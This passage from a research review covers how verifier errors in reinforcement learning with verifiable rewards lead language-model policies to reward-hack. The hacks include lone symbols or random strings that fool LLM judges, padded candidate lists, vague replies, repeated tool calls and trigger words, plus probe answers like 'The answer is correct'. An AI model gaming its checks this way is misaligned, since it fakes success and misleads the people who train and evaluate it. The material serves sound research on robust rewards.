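| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 | 29.6 |

The figures are average percentage accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks. The adjusted update was more accurate than the rules alone for all four models. It does not use GRPO's usual advantage, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the adjustment.

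The derivation assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains when errors also depend on style. For instance, under substring scoring, a list that contained the reference answer would still get the positive weight.

### Language models as judges

When a language model gave all the rewards (last column of the table), every trained model did worse than with the rules alone, and the Llama model ended up below its starting point.

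In an appendix, Cai and colleagues compare a rule-based checker with an LLM judge on 500 MATH problems. The checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. In one case, the judge accepted a response in which the policy had miscopied the sum in the question and then printed a long run of empty boxes.

The paper reports the 168 false positives as 33.6% of all 500 problems, but the rate among wrong answers must be higher. The policy was the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scores about 52% on these problems in the paper's main results. If it scored about the same here, at most about 240 answers were wrong, and the judge accepted at least 70% of them.

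That rate may not apply to language models in general. Cai and colleagues used TinyV as the LLM verifier in their experiments. If they also used it as the judge here, they used it outside its intended use, because Xu and colleagues had trained it only to review answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

Huang and colleagues show that a better audit score can coincide with a worse training run. They fine-tuned the small model from their hybrid on about 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o. On answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, its average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it in training and had GPT-4o score responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

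The training reward and the reward from GPT-4o stayed close until about step 450. The training reward then jumped, while the GPT-4o reward later fell steeply and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of random characters. In one case the reference answer was 0.3, and the verifier accepted a lone symbol, treating it in its written reasoning as the set {0.3}. The best checkpoint reached only 55.6%, compared with 55.0% with rules alone.

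The same verifier failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged at step 400, and accuracy peaked at 55.5%, compared with 58.7% under the rule-based verifier. On science questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, peaked at 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

The team then tested the verifiers on 471 problems paired with 13 kinds of deliberately worthless answers, including empty symbols, random characters and statements such as "The answer is correct". The table gives the percentage of these answers that each verifier accepted.

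| Verifier | Empty symbols | Random characters | Average of all 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 12.3 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5 | 10.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning made the small model easier to fool overall, although it accepted random characters less often. The 72-billion-parameter mathematics model did about as badly as the original small one, so size alone did not protect a verifier. xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, was almost never fooled. When xVerify replaced the small model in the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at every reported checkpoint, up to step 550.

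The probes did not predict every training result either. Before fine-tuning, the small model accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, yet the policy trained against it showed no sign of reward hacking. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. It might also have found the flaw in a longer run.

### Loose matching

The strict rules made nearly all their mistakes by rejecting correct answers, whereas the LLM judges were more prone to accept wrong ones. Outside mathematics, both kinds of verifier perform poorly even on ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on general questions in which a rule-based verifier scored 0.61 and a model-based one scored 0.69 on ROC-AUC, which measures how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

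Rule-based verifiers have high precision when they extract an answer and compare it with the reference. Substring scoring is also a fixed rule, but it accepts a match anywhere in the completion, so its errors resemble those of a lenient judge.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) applies two answer extractors to the same outputs on two true-or-false tests. The strict extractor requires a recognisable final answer. If there is none, the loose extractor takes the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the text. On one test, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 0.27 with the strict extractor and 0.86 with the loose one. The best model trained with RLVR scored 0.65 and 0.69 respectively. Training therefore more than doubled the strict score but seemed to make the model worse under the loose extractor.

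On the other test, the untrained model scored 0.36 under the strict rule and 0.71 under the loose one. Every response that the strict rule recorded as having no verdict had broken off before the end, so the loose rule's fallback was extracting verdicts from unfinished reasoning. With only two possible answers, a stray word often matches the correct one. Substring scoring would be looser still, since the correct word would not have to come last. In a small GSM8K study, described with the controlled experiments below, lenient matching had a precision of only 0.70.

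Precision also depends on the policy's outputs. In the earlier example, where the policy moves from single answers to lists, substring scoring has a precision of 98% when 1% of completions are lists and below 1% when 99% are.

An audit can find this weakness only if its test set contains such completions. None of the 13 kinds of junk that Huang and colleagues tried is a list of candidate answers, and Xin's wrong answers are altered versions of a single reference answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for false positives before training and comparing a permissive verifier with a stricter one. In its experiments on mathematics, tool calls and code, automated search exploited realistic verifier bugs to produce outputs with high reward and low correctness. For substring scoring, it would be enough to insert the reference answer somewhere in the reasoning of a completion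 whose final answer is wrong and see whether the reward changes.

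## Reports from training runs: longer answers, vague answers and changes of matching rule

Exploits that an audit misses sometimes appear in training. Developers training models for other purposes have mentioned them, sometimes in only a sentence or two, when explaining why they changed the reward. These remarks are evidence that the behaviour occurs, but they rarely include how often it occurred or which change stopped it.

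Several of these reports concern search agents, which are language models that query a search engine, read the results and give a short answer such as a name or a date. The padded answers in *MaskSearch*, described above, came from such agents. A person or place can have several names, so developers have a good reason to loosen the matching rule.

### Overlong answers in search agents

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained search agents without a search engine. A second language model wrote the search results instead. This avoided paying for hundreds of thousands of queries and let the team make the results less helpful as training went on. The prompt told the policy to put its answer between tags, without detailed explanation, and gave "Beijing" as an example.

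In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues used exact match as the reward. The policy tended to write excessively long answers, which raised the chance of including the correct one. The researchers called this reward hacking and switched to F1, which falls when an answer contains extra words.

Sun and colleagues called the faulty rule "exact match", which is puzzling because the term normally means that the answer and the reference answer are identical after normalisation. If the reference answer is "Beijing", then "Beijing, Shanghai or Nanjing" gets no reward, so the rule gives no incentive to add names. They define exact match in this strict sense for their evaluation, but they don't define it in their description of the reward. A substring rule would encourage the behaviour they saw, so the preliminary reward may have been a substring rule. The answers may also have grown for a reason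 unrelated to the reward.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also repeated the claim about exact match in *LeTS*. They chose an F1 reward for their search agents because exact match is "known to induce reward hacking behaviors". They cite R1-Searcher, an earlier search agent whose developers compared exact match, F1 and a substring rule called cover exact match. The substring rule was the one that produced long answers, so this evidence counts against substring matching, not exact match.

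Zhang and colleagues still use exact match in another part of their reward. They pick out the completions whose answers match exactly, and give the other completions in the group credit for retrieving documents similar to the ones those completions retrieved. A completion with a padded answer can earn some of the F1 reward, but it is never used as an example for the others.

The experiments of Sun and colleagues don't show how much the switch to F1 helped, because every reinforcement-learning method in their main comparison used F1. They do show that many answers had no padding. One of their 3-billion-parameter models scored 61.49% on a set of trivia questions under strict exact match, so at least that share of its answers contained no extra words, apart from any that normalisation removes.

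### What an F1 reward pays for a list

Token F1 compares the words of the answer with those of the reference answer. Precision, in this setting, is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, and it simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference answer)

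Suppose the question is which city hosted the 2008 Summer Olympics, and the reference answer is "Beijing". The answer "Beijing" has an F1 of 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1. The answer "Beijing, Tokyo, Seoul, Athens, Sydney" also has a recall of 1, but its precision is 1/5, so its F1 is 2 × 1/(5 + 1) ≈ 0.33. Substring scoring gives both answers 1, while strict exact match gives the list 0.

A list can still earn more than a single answer. If all the candidates are the same number of words long and have no words in common, a list of K candidates that includes the right one scores 2/(K + 1). The expected reward is that score multiplied by the probability that the right answer is in the list. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which a policy's four candidates have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of being right.

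| Candidates named | Substring scoring | Token F1 | Strict exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |

Under F1, the policy gets the highest expected reward by naming two candidates, even though an answer that does not choose between them is wrong. Adding a second candidate raises the expected reward whenever it is more than half as likely to be right as the first.

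F1 greatly reduces what a policy can gain from listing. On these assumptions, a list always earns less than twice the expected reward of the best single answer. With ten equally likely candidates, naming all ten raises the expected reward from 0.10 to 0.18 under F1 and to 1 under substring scoring. A policy trained with F1 should therefore write much shorter answers, though it may still hedge between two similarly likely candidates.

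F1 also rewards some wrong answers that name only one candidate. If the reference answer is "North Korea", the answer "South Korea" matches one of the two words and scores 0.5. That is more than the five-city list scored for including the right city. In a GRPO group where no other answer shares a word with the reference answer, training would reinforce "South Korea".

### When strict matching trains a worse model

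Strict exact match gives no reward for a list of different candidates, but it also rejects many correct answers. Zhang and colleagues scored their agents both by exact match and with a language model as judge. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, their 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned agent scored 43.16% by exact match and 63.69% by the judge. If the judge was right, exact match rejected about a third of the correct answers.

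Strict matching also did worse than both looser rules when the R1-Searcher developers used each as a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was a side experiment with a single random seed on a 7-billion-parameter model. The result is weak evidence on its own, but it counts against the idea that a stricter reward always trains a better model.

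Jayadas and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained it with GRPO to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and varied only the reward. The three rewards were strict exact match, token F1, and a version of F1 that gave 0.1 instead of zero to an answer in the right format with no matching words. All three scored only the last marked answer.

The team trained the model three times with each reward, using the same three random seeds, and tested it on seven sets of questions. The table gives average scores from the best checkpoint within the first 180 steps. Substring accuracy is the share of final answers that contain a reference answer, whether or not they also contain other words.

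| Training reward | Exact match, seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean exact match | Mean substring accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with format credit | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.353 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 | 0.370 |
| Strict exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| None (untrained model) | – | – | – | 0.092 | 0.146 |

The model trained on exact match scored lowest on exact match with all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, the chance that exact match would come last all three times would be 1 in 27. The chance that any one of the three rewards would come last every time would be 1 in 9, so the result could still be luck.

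The strict reward may also have been slower to take effect. The seed-44 run with exact match continued to step 310 and improved from 0.249 to 0.318, while the F1 run with the same seed reached 0.352 over that period. The team also chose the best checkpoints using the same questions it reported scores on, which probably inflates all the scores, perhaps by different amounts.

The difference seems to come mostly from unfinished attempts. On questions that needed several facts, 22.8% of attempts by the models trained on exact match ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% with F1 and 5.0% with F1 and format credit. When they did finish, the models trained on exact match seem to have answered about as well as the others. Among completed attempts that used two searches, the number at which all three did best, accuracy was 38.6% with exact match, 37.8% with F1 and 34.1% with F1 and format credit.

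Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the cause is how GRPO compares completions within a group. Early in training, fewer than 5% of completions matched exactly, and each group had only five. Even if those matches were spread evenly over the questions, nearly 80% of groups would contain none, giving the policy nothing to learn from. F1 can still distinguish between wrong answers when some share more words with the reference answer than others. The team did not record how much rewards varied within groups, so it could not test this explanation directly. If the explanation is right, larger groups might help as much as a looser reward.

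None of the runs used a substring reward, but the table's scores for substring accuracy and exact match give a rough measure of padding. An answer that passes the substring test but fails exact match contains the reference answer plus something else. Such answers made up 6.5% of the total after training with F1, 4.6% with F1 and format credit, and 2.9% with exact match. Training with F1 left more answers with extra text than training with exact match did, as the F1 formula would suggest. Some of that text may be harmless, such as a person's middle name, and some of the matches may be accidental.

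Even so, padding became less common after training with F1. Before training, about 37% of the answers that contained the reference answer also contained other text. That share fell to about 18% after training with F1 and to about 10% after training with exact match.

The training rewards were a poor guide to which model was best. At seed 44, the reward peaked at 0.358 with format credit and 0.314 with plain F1, but the extra reward came from wrong answers in the right format. The highest share of exact matches during training was lower with format credit (20.5%) than with plain F1 (21.9%).

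F1 has also failed as a training reward. Jayadas and colleagues describe a study of research agents with at least 3 billion parameters in which plain F1 did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving final answers. F1 beat exact match only after the researchers added a penalty on the agent's actions. The small agents trained with plain F1 never stopped answering, and nobody has yet found what determines whether a policy will.

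### Rewarding coverage without precision

The clearest example of why precision matters is a task in which the policy lists tool calls instead of answers. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve chemistry problems with software tools, such as a program that looks up a compound's molecular weight. Each problem came with a reference list of the calls needed to solve it, about three on average.

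In one run, the reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the policy made with the right arguments, so extra calls did not lower it. Another run used F1 instead, so that unnecessary and repeated calls lowered the reward. Both runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 100 steps. The team then compared the names of the tools each model called with those in the reference list.

| Training reward | Tool precision | Tool recall | Tool F1 |
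|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 85.09 | 86.17 | 85.62 |
| Recall on calls and arguments | 19.70 | 98.25 | 32.82 |
| F1 on calls and arguments | 94.33 | 89.98 | 92.11 |

The policy trained on recall found nearly all the right tools by calling far too many. It made 18.33 calls per problem, about half of them repeats, and in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. Its recall, the quantity closest to its reward, rose by 12 points, but its tool F1 fell far below the untrained model's. The policy trained with the F1 reward made 3.06 calls per problem and always finished.

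In Dariani and colleagues' experiments, the precision term raised tool F1 from 32.82 to 92.11, a gain of 59 points. They describe the effect as a rise to 95.38, but that figure is not a like-for-like comparison because it comes from a run that rewarded the choice of tools without checking their arguments. The experiments are stronger evidence than the remark in *ZEROSEARCH*, because the team held the model and the length of training constant and measured the behaviour under both rewards. But repeating a tool call is easier than guessing an unknown answer, so the effect may not be the same size in answer matching.

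One of the chemistry rewards included a form of substring scoring. Half of it depended on tool F1, and the other half on how many of the values returned by the reference calls appeared verbatim in the final answer. The main difficulty was false negatives. The policy reported 92% of numerical values to within 1%, but only 57% matched exactly, so the reward often counted rounded values as missing. Training was less stable than with the other F1 rewards.

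Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EAT YOUR PRECISION*, found the same imbalance between recall and precision in longer responses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions that have no single reference answer. A language model checked each response against a list of desirable points, and the standard reward was the weighted share of points it covered. Coverage rose quickly and levelled off, while the responses grew longer and contained more unnecessary or false statements.

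The team then added a measure of precision. A language model divided each response into units of about one sentence and judged whether each unit was necessary and correct. Sentences that made the same point shared the credit for it, so repetition earned no extra reward. The new reward was a weighted F1 score that combined this precision with coverage.

A separate language model, GPT-5.4, then compared the trained models' responses with those of the untrained model. It preferred the model trained on coverage alone in only 10.6% of comparisons, and the model trained with the precision term in 68.0%. That model's responses were also 2.6 times shorter, with similar coverage. A precision term can therefore help even when a response should contain many points. It is harder to apply to such responses because another model has to judge which sentences are necessary, whereas token F1 only counts words.

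### A vague answer to a counting question

A policy can also cover many candidate answers without listing any of them. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (GLM-V Team, 2025) reports an example from a pilot run with a model that answers questions about images. When asked to count something, the policy replied "a correct number between 0 and 10", and the language model acting as verifier accepted it.

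The reply is compatible with eleven different counts, so it works much like a list of eleven numbers. But matching rules that compare text would rarely reward it. If the correct count were 7, substring scoring would find no match, token F1 would be zero, and last-number extraction would record the answer as 10. The exploit worked because the verifier judged meaning and accepted a reply that was consistent with the reference answer but did not give it.

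*Gaming the Answer Matcher* prompted models to write vague answers, and the matchers generally gave them lower scores. The counting example shows that training can still lead a policy to a vague answer that a verifier accepts. One example cannot show how common such answers are, or whether a better verifier would have rejected this one.

The GLM-V Team trained one model on many kinds of task, including mathematics, reading charts and operating software. The team warns that a slight weakness in the reward for one skill can make the whole training run collapse. It built separate reward systems for different kinds of task and had the policy mark off its final answer. Because the team made these changes together, the pilot run cannot show how much marking off the answer contributed.

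## Controlled experiments: training against verifiers with known errors

Most of the training runs described so far recorded only one score for each completion, the one used for the updates. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that better logging cannot make up for this. Suppose a developer saves every prompt, completion, verdict and gradient, but has no other information about which answers are correct. If the verifier accepts both "17" and "16 or 17", the log will be the same whether or not the second answer should count as correct, because only the verdicts affect the updates.

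In a controlled experiment, a policy trains on a verifier with a planted error while an exact verifier scores the same completions. The policy never receives the exact verifier's scores. A second policy, trained on the exact verifier, shows how much the first could have learned.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues used sums of three to six decimal numbers from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems with known answers. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each of the 500 steps used 64 questions, with four completions per question. No question appeared twice, so the rewards at each step also measured performance on unseen questions. The exact verifier read the boxed number. The team set the difficulty so that the true reward began at about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with that verifier.

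The team then introduced different verifier errors in separate runs. Random errors flipped the verdict on 20% or 50% of either the wrong answers or the correct ones. Two systematic errors made the verifier reject correct answers depending on whether the completion contained a LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula. Others made it accept wrong answers close to the right sum, or any completion containing a certain word. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent on 500 new questions, averaged over 16 completions per question.

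| Error in the training verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None (exact verifier) | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
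| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right sum | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right sum | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any completion with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any completion with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With random errors or systematic false negatives, the true reward rose more slowly than with the exact verifier but mostly ended at a similar level. Egashira and colleagues call this effect "delay". The term fits Qwen3-1.7B, which finished at most 3.4 points below its exact-verifier result, better than OLMo3-7B, which finished 13.5 points below when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Longer training might have closed OLMo3-7B's gap, but the runs stopped at 500 steps.

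Policies can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the true reward rose at first, then stalled well below the level of the exact-verifier run, which the team calls a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all completions then earned the same reward, which left little difference within groups to learn from. Part of the gain before the plateau may reflect more consistent output rather than better arithmetic, since untrained Qwen3-1.7B already scored 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less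 random.

The word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, but "python" led to collapse, with accuracy far below that of the untrained model. The difference was even larger with 16 attempts per question. The Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" error found the right answer at least once on 90.0% of questions, nearly as often as the model trained on the exact verifier (91.0%), while the model trained with the "python" error did so on 4.0%.

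The verifier's error rate before training predicted these outcomes poorly. In one test, the team halved the range of near misses so that the verifier accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushed the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

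The main pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and on the larger OLMo3-32B. The pattern depended more on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. However, accepting near misses made this model collapse at most of the tolerances tested, where the two base models had only plateaued.

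### Conditional advantage

In the trigger-word experiments, the verifier rewards any completion that contains the trigger word, whatever its final answer. These experiments are the closest controlled analogue of substring scoring, in which the reference answer acts as the trigger.

Training reinforced each word together with the way of answering that accompanied it. With the "Certainly" error, the policy opened with "Certainly!" and then mostly worked out the sum correctly. With the "python" error, it wrote something like a Python program and made up the output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

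Egashira and colleagues measure whether that way of answering tends to be correct. They use the exact verifier's rewards to compute the advantage of each completion, A*, and average it over the completions that contain the trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × Σ A*(y), summed over all y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of completions that contain the trigger t, and |S_t| is their number. C(t) is the trigger's conditional advantage. It is positive if completions with the trigger are correct more often than others in their groups, and negative if less often.

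For example, in a group of four completions, two correct and two wrong, A* is +1 for the correct ones and −1 for the wrong ones. If "Certainly" appears in both correct completions and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If "python" appears only in the two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −1.

To test the idea, the team trained OLMo3-7B in about 60 runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Before this training, each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the model's completions. Four of the runs show the range of outcomes.

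| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |

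Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread and cause a plateau. Phrases with a negative one caused a collapse if they were common at the start but faded if rarer. The last two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, yet one policy ended near zero and the other did about as well as one trained with an exact verifier.

The rarer trigger probably fades, even though it always earns the full reward, because correct answers spread faster. If a phrase appears in 6% of completions, and completions are sampled independently, about 22% of groups of four contain it at least once. Correct answers, at 20% of completions, appear in about 59% of groups. Training may therefore make correct answers common before the phrase has spread much.

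Conditional advantage gives two different forecasts for substring scoring. In the earlier group of eight completions, the reference answer appears in two correct single answers and in two lists that end on a wrong value. With an exact verifier, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each list −0.58. The trigger "contains the reference answer" has a conditional advantage of +0.58, which suggests a plateau. However, if the trigger is listing alone, the conditional advantage is −0.58, which suggests a collapse if the untrained policy often produces lists and little harm if it rarely does.

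Lists also differ from trigger words because they earn the reward only when they contain the right answer. Egashira and colleagues ran a version in which "python" earned the false reward only some of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the word. A simple explanation is that correct arithmetic soon earned more than writing "python" did. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends only on the exact verifier's rewards, so the chance of a false reward cannot directly change it. If the simpler explanation is right, bare lists should spread mainly on hard questions, where listing adds most to the expected reward.

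### Occasional use of a correct verifier

A developer who cannot run an accurate verifier at every step may be able to run one at some steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between the faulty verifier and the exact one. When they used the exact verifier once every 10 steps, the errors that had caused a plateau mostly just delayed learning. The "python" run still collapsed at that rate, only slightly more slowly. Using the exact verifier every second step prevented the collapse.

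In most cases the policy kept using the trigger anyway. It learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning, so the faulty verifier accepted every completion and gave no learning signal. All further improvement came from the training steps that used the exact verifier. If substring scoring behaves the same way, occasional strict scoring would protect the accuracy of the final answer, but the policy would still mention as many candidate answers as before.

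### Lenient matching as a measure and as a reward

A small 2026 experiment on GSM8K compared three ordinary answer extractors instead of planting errors. It used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and a prompt that asked for the final answer in tags. The extractors were lenient matching (a form of substring scoring), last-number extraction and strict tags, which counted only a number between the tags.

The experimenter first measured how well each extractor judged 500 completions from the untrained model. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the final answer in each completion. On a separate sample of 50 completions, it agreed with the experimenter on 48, and the experimenter was wrong on the other two.

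| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient matching | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| Strict tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 |

Lenient matching accepted 57 wrong completions, compared with 5 for last-number extraction and 2 for strict tags. Strict tags rejected 96 of the 140 correct completions, largely because the untrained model often left the tags out.

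The experimenter then used lenient matching as the reward, with 100 training problems and eight completions per problem. Over 100 steps, the verifier reward rose from 0.377 to 0.498. Accuracy measured by the last number, a more precise extraction method, rose from 0.258 to 0.335, nearly two thirds as much as the reward.

The share of completions that put the answer in tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062. Lenient matching ignores tags, so the policy lost no reward by dropping them. An extractor that requires tags would have accepted at most about 6% of the final policy's completions, making the run look like a failure. The fall may be specific to this model or run, because tag use rose from 0.230 to 0.398 when the experimenter trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version with the same reward.

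Last-number accuracy did collapse when the experimenter rewarded only the use of tags, whatever the answer. It fell from 0.228 to 0.025, while tag use rose from 0.438 to 1.000. With a mixed reward of 70% lenient matching and 30% format, both measures rose, tag use to 0.838 and last-number accuracy to 0.325.

In a final comparison, the experimenter trained one model with each extractor as the accuracy reward. Each model answered the same 50 test problems, always choosing its most likely next token, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers. The last column comes from the evaluations during training, which sampled tokens at random and scored the last number.

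| Training reward | Judged accuracy, most likely tokens | Last-number accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Lenient matching | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Strict tags | 0.480 | 0.282 |

The most faithful extractor gave the worst judged result, 14 points below the untrained model, but that is a difference of only seven questions. The experiment used a single random seed, and the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points if the two scores were independent. Under random sampling, the same model improved by 6 points. The results are therefore too uncertain to rank the extractors as rewards, but they show that the extractor that best measures a fixed set of completions need not give the best result in a particular training run.

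Lenient matching did not cause a collapse here, which agrees with the first forecast from conditional advantage. Of the untrained model's completions that contained the reference answer, 70% were correct, compared with 28% of all completions. Rewarding a mention of the answer therefore mostly rewarded correct completions.

The run may also have been too short for the policy to discover a better exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two. The policy that Huang and colleagues trained against a fine-tuned judge took about 450 steps to exploit it.

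### Rewarding recall without precision

Dariani and colleagues' tool-call experiment showed that rewarding coverage can lead a policy to do far too much. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in written explanations, using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly.

In this task, access rules allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. A program can check all 124,416 possible combinations of feature values and find every smallest set of features that determines a given decision. The model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

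The exact reward is an F1 score for the features that the explanation cites, minus penalties for excess length and for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter to the decision, and recall is the share of a sufficient set that the explanation covers. The recall-only reward omits precision. Another faulty reward, sufficiency, measures how fully the cited features determine the decision, so an explanation can always maximize it by citing every feature.

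The team trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each reward and tested it on 96 decisions under rules it had not seen in training. The table shows one run for each faulty reward and the average of two runs for the exact reward.

| Training reward | Final verifier reward | Final true reward | Features cited, start and end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.731 | – |
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 | 4.7 → 3.9 |
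| Recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 | 6.0 → 7.5 |

The recall-only policy earned an almost perfect verifier reward, but its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.692. That drop is only about 1.5 standard errors. The gap of 0.179 to the exact-reward runs is much clearer, so the main harm was the improvement that the policy missed. Its explanations cited more features but shrank from 70 words to 60, so a penalty on length alone probably would not have stopped the padding.

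The team repeated the experiment with a second implementation of the training code. The recall-only policy again cited more features than the exact-reward policy, an average of 2.85 more, and its true reward was 0.122 lower. The sufficiency reward lowered true reward less consistently, by 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later ones. Differences in the adapter or numerical precision did not explain this gap.

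Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the exploit does harm only once a policy reaches a certain level of competence. The sufficiency reward at first did no measurable damage to a weaker model, Phi-3.5-mini. When they gave the model more supervised training before reinforcement learning, the same reward lowered its score by 0.087.

They also audited the verifiers before training by measuring how often each one scored the worse of two explanations higher. The test set included padded explanations that cited every feature, which the audits of answer extractors above lacked. The recall-only verifier ranked the worse explanation higher in 13% of pairs, with ties counted as half an error, and on average scored explanations too high. Another verifier, whose rule set was missing one rule, often gave the wrong score but ranked explanations almost correctly, and policies trained on it did about as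 well as those trained on the exact reward. Under GRPO, errors in ranking can therefore matter more than errors in the size of the reward.

### False positives tied to particular questions

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found much less harm from naturally occurring verifier errors. The researcher preregistered the main hypotheses, sample sizes and decision thresholds, fixing them before collecting the relevant data.

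The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short programming tasks for 400 steps. For each of five seeds, one run used the original tests, about three per task, and an otherwise identical run used a different set of about 105 per task. The final evaluation scored both policies on 292 held-out tasks, using test sets of the larger kind.

The policy trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward but scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that loss was 0.75 points, below the preregistered limit of 1.5.

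Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set, the researcher classified about 48% as actually wrong. Many of the others failed because the larger tests had problems, such as invalid inputs or rejections of correct code. The share of false positives among rewarded programs rose only slightly, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. The researcher examined 11 persistent sources of false positives by sampling new programs from the base models and looking at those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. In 9 of the 11 cases, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as it was after training. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without making them more common.

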